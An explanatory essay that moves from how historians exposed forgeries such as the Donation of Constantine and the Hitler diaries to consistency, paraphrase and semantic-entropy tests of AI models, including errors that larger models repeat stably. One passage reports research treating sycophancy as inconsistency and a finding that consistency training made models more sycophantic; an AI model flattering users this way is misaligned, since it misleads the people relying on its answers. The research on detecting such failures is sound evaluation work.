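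Some records also contradicted the Donation. Eutropius, a historian who had served under Constantine's nephew Julian, wrote that Rome had never surrendered part of its empire until Julian's successor, Jovian, gave up territory to Persia. Valla also owned coins of Constantine and many later emperors, but had never heard of a coin that a pope had issued as ruler of Rome in that period.

Valla then checked the source cited for the Donation. The version in the standard collection of church law cited the *Acts of Sylvester* and added that Pope Gelasius had confirmed that the work was widely read. Valla agreed that it was, but he had seen a great many copies and the grant was not in them.

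The Latin was wrong too. The forger included "satraps", a word for Persian governors, among Constantine's officials. Coleman lists this among the usages that point to the eighth century, when the word could refer to Roman officials.

Valla was less convincing about what people would have done. He composed long speeches in which Constantine's sons, the Senate and Sylvester himself object to the gift. In Sylvester's speech, Valla assumes that the pope had no wish for earthly power, which was not true of every pope. Valla also supported his case with a letter in which Sylvester's predecessor lists Constantine's gifts to the Church and mentions no empire. He accepted the letter as genuine, but it was another forgery, from the same ninth-century collection that had made the Donation widely known.

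### The Hitler diaries

On 22 April 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that its reporter Gerd Heidemann had found Hitler's diaries, in sixty handwritten volumes. The forger Konrad Kujau had written them. Josef Henke, the archivist who examined them for West Germany's Federal Archives, describes the tests in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*.

Handwriting analysis failed first. *Stern* had consulted an American expert and a Swiss one, who compared the diaries with supposed samples of Hitler's writing from the same source. They correctly concluded that one person had written everything, but wrongly identified that person as Hitler. When a forger also supplies the comparison samples, a match is no evidence that the document is genuine.

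Contaminated samples explain only part of the failure. In 1982 a state police laboratory compared papers from Heidemann's collection with genuine Hitler autographs from the Federal Archives and also thought the writing was Hitler's. Kujau was a skilled imitator, and there was little genuine material to compare because Hitler disliked writing. According to EBSCO's *Hitler Diaries hoax*, handwriting experts later concluded that the writing did not match.

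The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper made a different mistake. He had seen the diaries together with other papers from Heidemann's collection, and argued in *The Times* that a whole coherent archive would be much harder to forge than single documents. The archive was coherent partly because Kujau had forged much of it. Trevor-Roper publicly expressed doubts two days later.

Tests of the paper would have stopped publication if *Stern* had waited for them. On 28 March, nearly four weeks before the announcement, a government expert told Heidemann and Henke that at least one sheet might contain a whitener unknown in Hitler's lifetime, but wanted to consult a paper chemist before deciding. Government laboratories later established that the paper, binding and ink dated from after the early 1940s. The whitener did not exist until 1954, and the binding contained polyester threads.

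Meanwhile, Henke and his colleague Klaus Oldenhage read three volumes separately, so that neither would influence the other. A newspaper reader of the time could have known almost everything in them. The volumes did not mention major decisions that historians had since discovered in government files. The two archivists found this suspicious, but a dictator's real diary might also be dull, so they looked for definite errors.

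One error was in the diary entry for 9 January 1934, in which Hitler tries to dissuade President Hindenburg from sparing Marinus van der Lubbe, whom the Nazis blamed for burning down the parliament building. Records of the Reich Chancellery showed that Hindenburg had refused to spare him three days earlier. Another entry, from June 1934, gave the justice minister a title that did not officially exist until October.

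Some officials at the interior ministry still wanted more, so *Stern* sent four further volumes. Within hours the archivists had found Kujau's sources. He had taken much of the text from the Nazi party newspaper and from Max Domarus's postwar collection of Hitler's speeches, copying many of their mistakes and adding his own. In August 1937, for example, Hitler sent General Ritter von Epp a telegram congratulating him on the fiftieth anniversary of joining the army. Kujau reversed the two men, so in the diary Epp congratulates Hitler, which would mean Hitler had joined the army in 1887, two years before he was born.

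Domarus had relied heavily on the party newspaper, so someone who checked the diaries against both would have found a great deal of agreement, much of which came from the newspaper alone.

The exposure showed that Hitler had not written the diaries, but for decades hardly anyone examined what Kujau had wanted readers to believe. The press had portrayed him as a clever swindler who wanted money. House of the Wannsee Conference's *Kujau's Hitler and the Wannsee Conference* reports that when two experts read the full texts about forty years later, they immediately recognised Holocaust denial in them. Internal criticism, which includes questions about an author's motives, is therefore useful even for a document that has failed external criticism.

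### The Gospel of Jesus's Wife

In September 2012 Karen King, a historian at Harvard Divinity School, presented a scrap of papyrus written in Coptic, the language of early Egyptian Christians. It contained the words "Jesus said to them, 'My wife...'" Its owner, who wished to remain anonymous, had lent it to her.

The laboratory tests found nothing wrong. Radiocarbon dating put the papyrus between 659 and 869, and the ink appeared consistent with ancient recipes. Bernhard's *The Gospel of Jesus' Wife* (2015) explains why these results were weak evidence of authenticity. Dealers sell blank pieces of ancient papyrus, as King had acknowledged in 2012, and carbon ink is easy to make, so a careful forger's fragment could pass almost as often as a genuine one. Laboratory tests were decisive against the Hitler diaries because the diaries failed them.

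The wording was more revealing. Within three days Francis Watson, a New Testament scholar, argued that someone had assembled the text from pieces of the *Gospel of Thomas*, an early collection of sayings of Jesus. Nearly all the fragment's phrases came from *Thomas*. Ancient authors also borrowed from earlier texts, so this was not conclusive. But the fragment also split a word between lines at the same place as the only surviving Coptic manuscript of *Thomas*.

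Andrew Bernhard then identified a likely source, an online edition by Michael Grondin with an English translation under each Coptic word. According to Bernhard's *How The Gospel of Jesus's Wife might have been composed* (2012), a forger who used it would have needed only basic Coptic. In 2002 Grondin issued a PDF of his edition that accidentally left out one letter, which marks the object of a verb, before the word for "life". The fragment lacks the same letter, which appears in the ancient manuscript and in every other version of Grondin's edition.

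King replied that ancient writers sometimes omitted this marker, and gave four examples from three fourth-century letters. An ancient scribe could therefore have left it out by chance, but a forger who copied the phrase from the PDF would almost certainly have done so. If an ancient scribe would have omitted it one time in fifty, the omission is nearly 50 times as likely if a forger copied the phrase as if an ancient scribe wrote it.

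Bernhard lists five such oddities in a text with only seven lines of more than one word. Each could have an innocent explanation, but the forger's use of Grondin's edition explains them all. Critics who search a text for oddities will usually find some, so the number alone is weaker evidence than it seems. The missing letter is better evidence because it points to one particular edition.

A second papyrus from the same owner, with part of the Gospel of John, also turned out to be a forgery. Laboratories had tested it alongside the first and obtained similar results. In April 2014 the Coptic scholar Christian Askeland noticed that its line breaks came from a 1924 printed edition of another manuscript. Because the handwriting on the two fragments was the same or very similar, the second fragment, which might have supported the first, became evidence against it.

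One contributor to a July 2015 journal issue on the fragment wrote in *Christianity Today* that the articles had established the forgery beyond reasonable doubt. The fragment's provenance was still unclear. In June 2016 the journalist Ariel Sabar identified the owner in *The Atlantic* as Walter Fritz, a Florida businessman who had studied Egyptology in Berlin. Fritz said he had bought the papyri from Hans-Ulrich Laukamp, who had since died. People who had known Laukamp told Sabar he had no interest in antiquities. Fritz himself had supplied the papers supporting his account of the purchase, so they were no more independent than the handwriting samples for the Hitler diaries. Fritz denied forging the fragment, but King said the investigation made forgery the more likely explanation.

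### What a forger can and cannot fit

A forger studies the same sources that a careful reader will use to check the forgery. Suppose a genuine diary would agree with newspapers of the time in 95% of the entries a reader can check. A forger who works from those newspapers can also reach 95%, so each match is as likely in a forgery as in a genuine diary (a likelihood ratio of 1).

A forger has to guess what unpublished records contain. If he guesses right 20% of the time and a genuine diary matches them 95% of the time, each match has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, and three independent matches have a combined ratio of about 107. A mismatch divides the odds that the diary is genuine by 16. The Reich Chancellery's file on van der Lubbe provided this kind of check.

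Knowledge discovered after a forgery was made provides an even better test, because the forger cannot have planned for it. Langlois and Seignobos say that scholars proved some supposedly Phoenician inscriptions from South America to be older than a certain German dissertation on Phoenician grammar, presumably because the forger had broken a rule that the dissertation was the first to describe. A genuine inscription would have followed the rule whether or not modern scholars knew of it.

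The missing Coptic letter was a different kind of weakness, because the forger had followed a modern source so closely that he reproduced its mistake. He could have avoided this by checking the phrase against a photograph of the manuscript, and anyone who has read about the case now knows to do so.

In *Forgers and Critics* (1990), the historian Anthony Grafton calls forgery the "criminal sibling" of criticism because each has developed in response to the other. A forger has to imagine both how a text looked when it was new and how it should look after centuries, and usually lets some habit of his own time slip in. Some people were both forgers and critics. Erasmus exposed the supposed letters between Seneca and St Paul as fiction, but he also forged a work that he attributed to St Cyprian. Annius of Viterbo, who invented ancient histories in the 1490s, also promoted rules for telling genuine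 sources from false ones.

Once forgers know a test, passing it is weaker evidence that a document is genuine. Grafton estimates that perhaps half the legal documents from Merovingian France (before the mid-eighth century) are fakes. Langlois and Seignobos say that a Merovingian charter without the usual formulas must be fake. But a forger who has a genuine charter can copy the formulas. If every genuine charter has them and so do 80% of the fakes, finding them raises the probability that a charter is genuine from 50% to only 56%.

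### When reading the text is enough

Valla exposed the Donation without laboratory tests, which could not have helped him because he had only a text that scribes had copied for centuries. Henke thought any historian who knew recent German history could have exposed the diaries by reading them. So internal criticism, in Coleman's sense, can be enough to prove that a document is forged.

Valla drew one of his arguments almost entirely from the document itself. In the deed, Constantine places Sylvester above the bishop of Constantinople, but later announces that he will build a new city at Byzantium and name it after himself. That city was Constantinople, so it could not yet have had a bishop. A forger who knew Constantinople only as a great Christian city could easily miss this contradiction.

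Most of Valla's other arguments depended on his outside knowledge of Roman history, coins and Latin. He could detect the forgery just by reading it because he knew more about Constantine's world than the forger did. A reader who knew only the legend of Sylvester would have found the Donation very consistent with it.

Such knowledge can also mislead a critic who trusts it too much. Langlois and Seignobos describe how Jean Hardouin, a French Jesuit, decided that medieval monks had written the works of Virgil and Horace. Other scholars condemned the genuine writings of Hroswitha, a tenth-century German nun, as forgeries.

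## Consistency and paraphrase tests on AI systems

Consistency tests are much easier to run on AI systems than on people. A suspect can memorise his story before the next interview, but a language model usually starts each new session with no record of its earlier answers. A tester can therefore ask it the same question a hundred times, or a hundred related questions, in separate sessions without its earlier answers helping it stay consistent. These tests are most useful when nobody can check the answers directly, because the system is better than any human judge or because the questions are about the future.

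### The general form of a consistency test

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave these tests a common form:

if the inputs stand in relation R, the correct outputs must stand in relation S

No football team can win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must therefore give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second figure is 40%, at least one of the two is wrong. A tester can know this without knowing how good Argentina is but, as with any contradiction, the test does not show which figure is wrong.

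Software engineers use the same idea, under the name of metamorphic testing, on programs whose correct output they don't know.

### Equivalent positions in chess

Fluri and colleagues tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. The engine scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Few people could say whether a particular score is right, but a beginner can see that certain positions should get the same score. Swapping the two colours should not change the score, and neither should making a player's only legal move. If the board has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or reflecting it should not change the score either. The score should stay about the same after the engine's recommended move.

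| Positions compared | Number tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | Scores differ by more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected boards | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% |
| Before and after the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Before and after a forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% |
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |

The rotated boards were artificial, since positions without pawns are rare in master games. But some failures occurred in real games. In one, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then gave Black no chance after that move was made.

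Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before scoring reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for boards on which the engine would contradict itself found up to nine times as many large failures as random testing did. A low failure rate on random questions is therefore weak evidence of how a system behaves in the worst cases.

An engine that scored every position 0 would pass all four checks. So would one that overrated a certain kind of attack by the same amount whichever way the board was turned.

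### Rewording the question

In a paraphrase test, the tester asks a model the same question in different words. For example, the answer to "Will the share of Cavendish bananas in global exports fall below 50% by 2035?" should not depend on the wording. When Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-4 several versions of each of 104 forecasting questions, its probabilities differed by more than 20 percentage points on 12.5% of them. They also repeated questions word for word to measure how much the answers varied by chance. This variation accounted for less than a fifth of the large differences, so most of them came from the wording.

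The researchers also tested an older model that predicted whether a legal case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the model's prediction, but rewording the fact it gave the most weight reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

The test works only if the two versions mean the same thing, so the researchers checked the paraphrases by hand. If a reader could reasonably take the versions to describe different events, two different answers may both be right.

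One variant of these tests keeps the question the same and changes only what the user seems to want to hear. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, as this kind of inconsistency. Each flattering answer may look reasonable alone, and a tester can see the fault only by comparing the answers given to users with opposite views.

### Negation and other logical relations

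GPT-4 gave probabilities for 175 forecasting questions and, separately, for their negations. Each pair should add up to 1, but 10.9% of the totals were off by more than 0.2. It did much worse on Bayes' theorem, violating it by more than 0.2 in 58.8% of 51 cases. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, failed more often on both tests.

Other tests check whether a judgment changes in the right direction when the facts change. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making some details of their criminal records better or worse. For 78 suspects, it refused bail on the original record and approved it on a worse one. Hardly anyone thinks a worse record should help a suspect get bail, even though people disagree about who should get it.

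A tester can also ask a model about a group of connected facts. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tests a target fact alongside related facts, and treats consistent answers across the group as a sign that the model has a structured belief rather than an isolated association.

### Resampling, voting and semantic entropy

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The simplest way to use this is to ask the question many times, take the most common answer, and treat its share of all the answers as a measure of confidence. But a program that compares answers word for word will count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement.

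Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this problem by counting meanings. One of their questions asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The right answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12D instead. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the question ten times.
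2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, where p is the share of the answers in each group:

semantic entropy = −(p<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>2</sub> + …)

Suppose seven answers name G12C and three name G12D, all in different words. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 log<sub>2</sub> 0.7 + 0.3 log<sub>2</sub> 0.3), or 0.88 bits. If every wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be 3.32 bits, the highest possible for ten answers. If all ten meant the same thing, it would be 0.

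Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If the three minority answers each named a different protein, G12C would still have 70% of the votes, but the entropy would rise to 1.36 bits.

The full version of the method also uses the probabilities the model assigns to its words, but simple counting worked about as well. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. The models dated from 2023.

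The method can raise a false alarm when it groups answers wrongly. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes gave the exact date and sometimes only the year, and the method put these answers in different groups. A more serious problem is that the method misses errors a model makes every time, because consistent answers have an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed the method for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

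### Asking a model to judge its own answer

Steven Schwartz used a crude form of this test when he asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had supplied were real. In more precise forms, researchers ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, or ask it whether the answer is true or false and measure the probability it assigns to the word "True".

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) compared resampling with asking a model whether its answer is true or false and asking it to state its confidence. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions from a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The share of answers that agreed had an AUROC of 0.825 for distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The true-or-false question scored 0.596 and stated confidence 0.559, little better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

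The model's stated confidence was close to 1 for almost every answer. When it gave several incompatible answers to one question, its confidence in them should have added up to 1, but the total was off by about 5 on average.

Near-certainty can also make a model look coherent. Some questions have two steps, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. Once a model has the director's name, it should be at least as confident about the birthplace as about the whole question. Stated confidence violated this rule on only 4.9% of questions, while confidence measured by resampling answers violated it on 31%. But a model that reports nearly 100% confidence for both has little room to violate the rule. Resampling therefore appeared less coherent, even though it was the best measure for detecting truth. Paraphrasing a question also changed the share of resampled answers that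 agreed by 16 percentage points on average.

Self-judgement was stronger in the study by Farquhar and colleagues, where a true-or-false test that also showed the model some alternative answers and a few worked examples reached 0.698. Performance on this test seemed to improve with model size.

### Ten checks on forecasters

Forecasts are a good way to test whether consistency goes with accuracy, because the outcomes eventually become known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether forecasts from eight language models, some with more than one kind of prompt, satisfied ten logical relations. To compare different kinds of violation, they measured each by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

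In this imaginary market, a trader who moves the price of a claim from a to p gains log(p/a) if the claim is true and log((1 − p)/(1 − a)) if it is false. Suppose a model's probabilities set the starting prices, a for a claim and b for its negation. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p.

1. If the claim is true, the two trades together gain log(p/a) + log(p/(1 − b)).
2. If it is false, they gain log((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + log((1 − p)/b).
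3. The first amount rises with p and the second falls, so the guaranteed profit is greatest where they are equal. Solving for p and substituting gives:

guaranteed profit = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, the best p is about 0.45 and the profit is 0.01, the researchers' threshold for failing a check. If a is 0.89 and b is 0.01, the sum is also 0.1 away from 1, but the profit is 0.057. The larger profit is sensible because the model has in effect given the claim both an 11% and a 1% chance of being false, a much bigger disagreement than one between 50% and 40%.

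The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. They used one set of questions from prediction websites and another that a language model had written from news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate. The last column shows how a forecaster that answers 50% to everything does on each rule.

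| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | Does 50% for everything pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
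| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | P(A or B) is no lower than P(A) or P(B), and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
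| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. By the rules in the table, such a forecaster passes seven of the ten checks. The three checks it fails had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions, and two of them had the highest on the website questions. This may be partly luck, since there were so few forecasters, but it makes sense that a check is more informative if a forecaster can't pass it through ignorance alone.

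When the researchers combined all ten checks, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. Some of this reflects better models doing most things better. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge that doesn't involve forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Consistency was therefore a slightly better guide to forecasting accuracy than MMLU performance.

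Consistency checks are faster than waiting for outcomes because they can score a forecaster before the answers are known. Researchers have published 3,000 such checks on questions that will not have answers until 2028, and anyone can already use them.

### More consistency without more accuracy

Even if consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, making a forecaster more consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts. For each question, their program also asked the model a related one, such as the negation, and replaced the original forecast with the price that a trader would choose. Some versions repeated the process up to four times. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate.

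The gain is so small because the patch only finds a compromise between the two forecasts, without adding information about whether the claim is true. In the earlier example, it changes forecasts of 0.5 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the claim is true, the first forecast gets worse and the second gets better, and their combined squared error falls only from 0.61 to 0.606.

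Fluri and colleagues had found something similar with prompts. When they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its large negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Its performance on Bayes' theorem did not change significantly.

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train models for consistency, because ordinary training scores each answer separately and so cannot penalise conflicts between answers. They would also train models on correct answers, since a model could otherwise be consistent trivially, for instance by always giving the same reply. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

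The correlations in the table come from models that were not trained to pass these checks. They may not hold for models that were, much as a charter's formulas became weaker evidence of authenticity once forgers learned to copy them.

### Whether the probabilities of current models obey the axioms

Newer models still violate the probability axioms, some much more than others. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a share's next-day return would fall in various ranges. One model gave 0.4000 to the range just below zero and 0.3833 to the range just above it, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A bettor could exploit this for a guaranteed profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

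The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was more coherent than much newer models, including Claude Fable 5. More coherent models tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91), but accuracy varied far less than coherence, with Brier scores ranging from 0.197 to 0.216.

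Small changes to the prompt had large effects on GPT-OSS-120B. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made its forecasts less coherent, while asking for all 14 probabilities in a single query removed nearly all the incoherence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports the same contrast more generally. It found frequent violations of coherence between separate conversations, while stronger models were mostly coherent within one. Separate sessions are the harder test because a model given the related questions together can make its probabilities consistent.

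How a tester obtains a model's probabilities also affects how consistent they appear. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, and the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of 160 items had exactly one correct label out of three. The researchers asked separately whether a label applied and whether it did not, then measured how far the sum of the two probabilities was from 1. The average gap was 0.064 for Jev. For Qwen, it was 0.122 when the model wrote out its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers read them from the likelihood that its first word would be "yes" or "no". With the second method, Qwen favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When it wrote out its probabilities, it more often made the opposite error, favouring "yes" for both.

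Jev's gap was about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. Jev also gave the three labels probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. Li and colleagues note that a system could pass all their checks without reading the item, by always giving each label a probability of 1/3 and its negation 2/3.

### Whether a model's answers express one set of beliefs

People also contradict themselves when they put numbers on their opinions, but it is still useful to say that they believe things. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore ask only whether a single degree of belief can predict a model's responses to many different prompts. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used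 three prompts to ask how probable something was and 13 to ask for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They then inferred a degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability provided more than 90% of this predictive power in the best models. Weaker models were less predictable and often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

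Even so, one model can hold different beliefs on different occasions. Smolin and Wilder had two mid-range models start reasoning about the same case several times, and about half of the variation in the models' final probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they had started. Asking a model the same question again may therefore sample several opinions instead of measuring one repeatedly.

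A model's answers can also stay consistent when the belief behind them changes. In a guessing game studied in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), a model secretly chooses an item and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If its choice changes from a dog to a cat after it has confirmed only that the item is a four-legged pet, the player sees no contradiction. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes the related point that a model's decisions can match its stated beliefs even if those beliefs violate the probability axioms.

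A model can pass all of these tests of belief even when the belief is false. If it wrongly believes a patient is healthy, it can give a low probability of disease, decline a diagnostic test and turn down a bet that the patient is ill, and these responses will be consistent with each other.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | That the answer depends on phrasing or on what the user seems to want | Which version got the right answer, or an error that survives rewording |
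| Negation and other logical relations | That at least one answer is wrong | Which answer is wrong, or errors that fit together |
| Resampling with a vote | Which answer the model gives most often, and how often | Whether its usual answer is right |
| Semantic entropy | That the meaning of the answer varies, and not just the wording | An error with the same meaning every time |
| Asking the model to judge its answer | Answers that the model itself rates as doubtful | Errors about which it is confident |
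| Guaranteed betting profit | How badly a set of probabilities violates the axioms | How close the probabilities are to the truth |
| Predicting answers from one inferred belief | Whether the model's answers and decisions fit a single belief | Whether that belief is true |

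## Why consistency tests separate truth from error less well in more capable models

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it may repeat a larger share of them every time someone asks. An answer is stable if its meaning stays the same when a tester repeats or rewords the question. The likelihood ratio of a stable answer is the chance that a right answer is stable divided by the chance that a wrong one is. The table uses invented figures for a weak model and a strong one.

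| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 90% |
| Right answers that are stable | 90% | 98% |
| Wrong answers that are stable | 20% | 70% |
| Likelihood ratio of a stable answer | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Chance that a stable answer is right | 87% | 93% |
| Chance that an unstable answer is right | 16% | 38% |

Out of 1,000 answers each, the weak model gives 80 that are stable but wrong, and the strong model gives 70. The strong model's ratio is lower because its unstable errors, the only ones the test can catch, have fallen from 320 to 30. A stable answer from the strong model still deserves more trust, but nearly all of that trust comes from the model's record of accuracy. Passing the test raises confidence in the weak model's answer from 60% to 87%, but in the strong model's answer only from 90% to 93%.

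An unstable answer from the strong model is still a useful warning, since it lowers the probability that the answer is correct from 90% to 38%. But only 48 of the 1,000 answers are unstable, and the test misses 70 of the 100 errors.

If half of a model's errors are stable, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if every right answer is stable too. If 70% of the errors are stable, it cannot exceed 1.43.

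### Errors that survive fifteen repetitions

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted how many errors of each kind models make. They took a model's most likely answer to a question and drew 15 more answers at random. An error counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. They tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

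The researchers suggest that common misconceptions in the training text, or biases from later training, may cause self-consistent errors, but they did not test this. More training should help when a model answers inconsistently because it has only partly learned a fact, but more text that repeats a popular mistake will not correct a model that has already learned it.

They also tested how well several methods separate errors from correct answers. The table shows each method's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

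| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The 0.46 partly reflects how the researchers chose the errors, since semantic entropy cannot flag an answer whose meaning never varies. The result for word probabilities is only a little more surprising, because a model that gives the same answer every time usually assigns it a high probability. The classifier's result is better evidence that self-consistent errors are hard to detect, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and did not depend on resampling, yet still did worse on them.

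### Results from newer models

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) provide the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked the models finance questions and then changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options. They scored consistency from 0 to 1, where 1 means every version got the same answer, and treated 0.8 or more as consistent.

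The models were right 91.3% of the time. Their right answers were consistent 92.5% of the time and their wrong answers 60.2% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Passing the test therefore raised the chance that an answer was right from 91.3% to 94.2%, much as in the invented example of the strong model. Keeping only consistent answers would cut the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. A stricter threshold hardly helped, because most of the consistent errors were identical in every version.

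The share of errors that were consistent varied with the type of question. It was 48% on the easier of two levels of a professional exam for financial analysts and 83% on questions that required calculations from financial tables. The likelihood ratio for the table questions therefore could not have been above about 1.2. The researchers did not test weaker models on the same questions, so their figures cannot establish a trend.

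In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, participants in a graduate course asked GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini difficult science questions, with 50 samples for each question. At least 80% of the samples gave the same answer on 77% of questions for GPT-4.1 and 62% for mini. On those questions, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 36% for mini. Given the models' overall accuracy, these figures imply that high agreement had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for GPT-4.1 and 1.6 for mini.

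But GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than mini on these questions (48% against 52%), so the comparison shows that a model can become more consistent without becoming more capable. In a small test of three Claude models on 48 questions, agreement predicted correctness best for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6, less well for the larger Opus 4.7, and least well for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Models can also become more consistent in their errors when they reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off, without otherwise changing the models, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question were identical. On a general knowledge test with ten options per question, turning reasoning on raised this rate from 59% to 77% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The rate rose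 in all ten comparisons, across two models and five sets of questions.

Yet agreement among eight samples remained a good guide to correctness. With reasoning on, its AUROC on competition mathematics was 0.918 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.939 for the larger one. On four other sets of questions, it was 0.805 and 0.830. Switching reasoning off raised these figures by 0.02 to 0.06. So reasoning made agreement slightly less informative, but agreement was slightly more informative in the larger model, contrary to a simple decline with model size.

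Some evidence suggests that false claims become more stable as models get larger. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the semantic entropy of unsupported claims in long answers from Qwen3 models. For the first such claim in a run, average entropy fell from 0.37 in the smallest model tested to 0.26 in one with 8 billion parameters. Unsupported claims that directly followed another had entropy about 30% lower still, so a detector would be less likely to flag a model that was building on its own unsupported claims. These figures cover only false claims. If the entropy of true claims fell as much, the test might still separate the two equally well.

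### Mistakes in the answer key

Wrong answer keys can make a strong model's errors look more stable than they are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. A strong model may answer all 20 correctly every time, and these answers will be scored as 20 stable errors. They would make up a fifth of the strong model's errors if it had 100 recorded errors, but at most a twentieth of a weak model's 400. The measured share of stable errors would then rise with accuracy even if the share of real errors that are stable did not.

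Ding found signs of this problem. Some of the science questions seemed ambiguous or wrongly marked, and GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models disagreed with the official answer on six of 46 questions.

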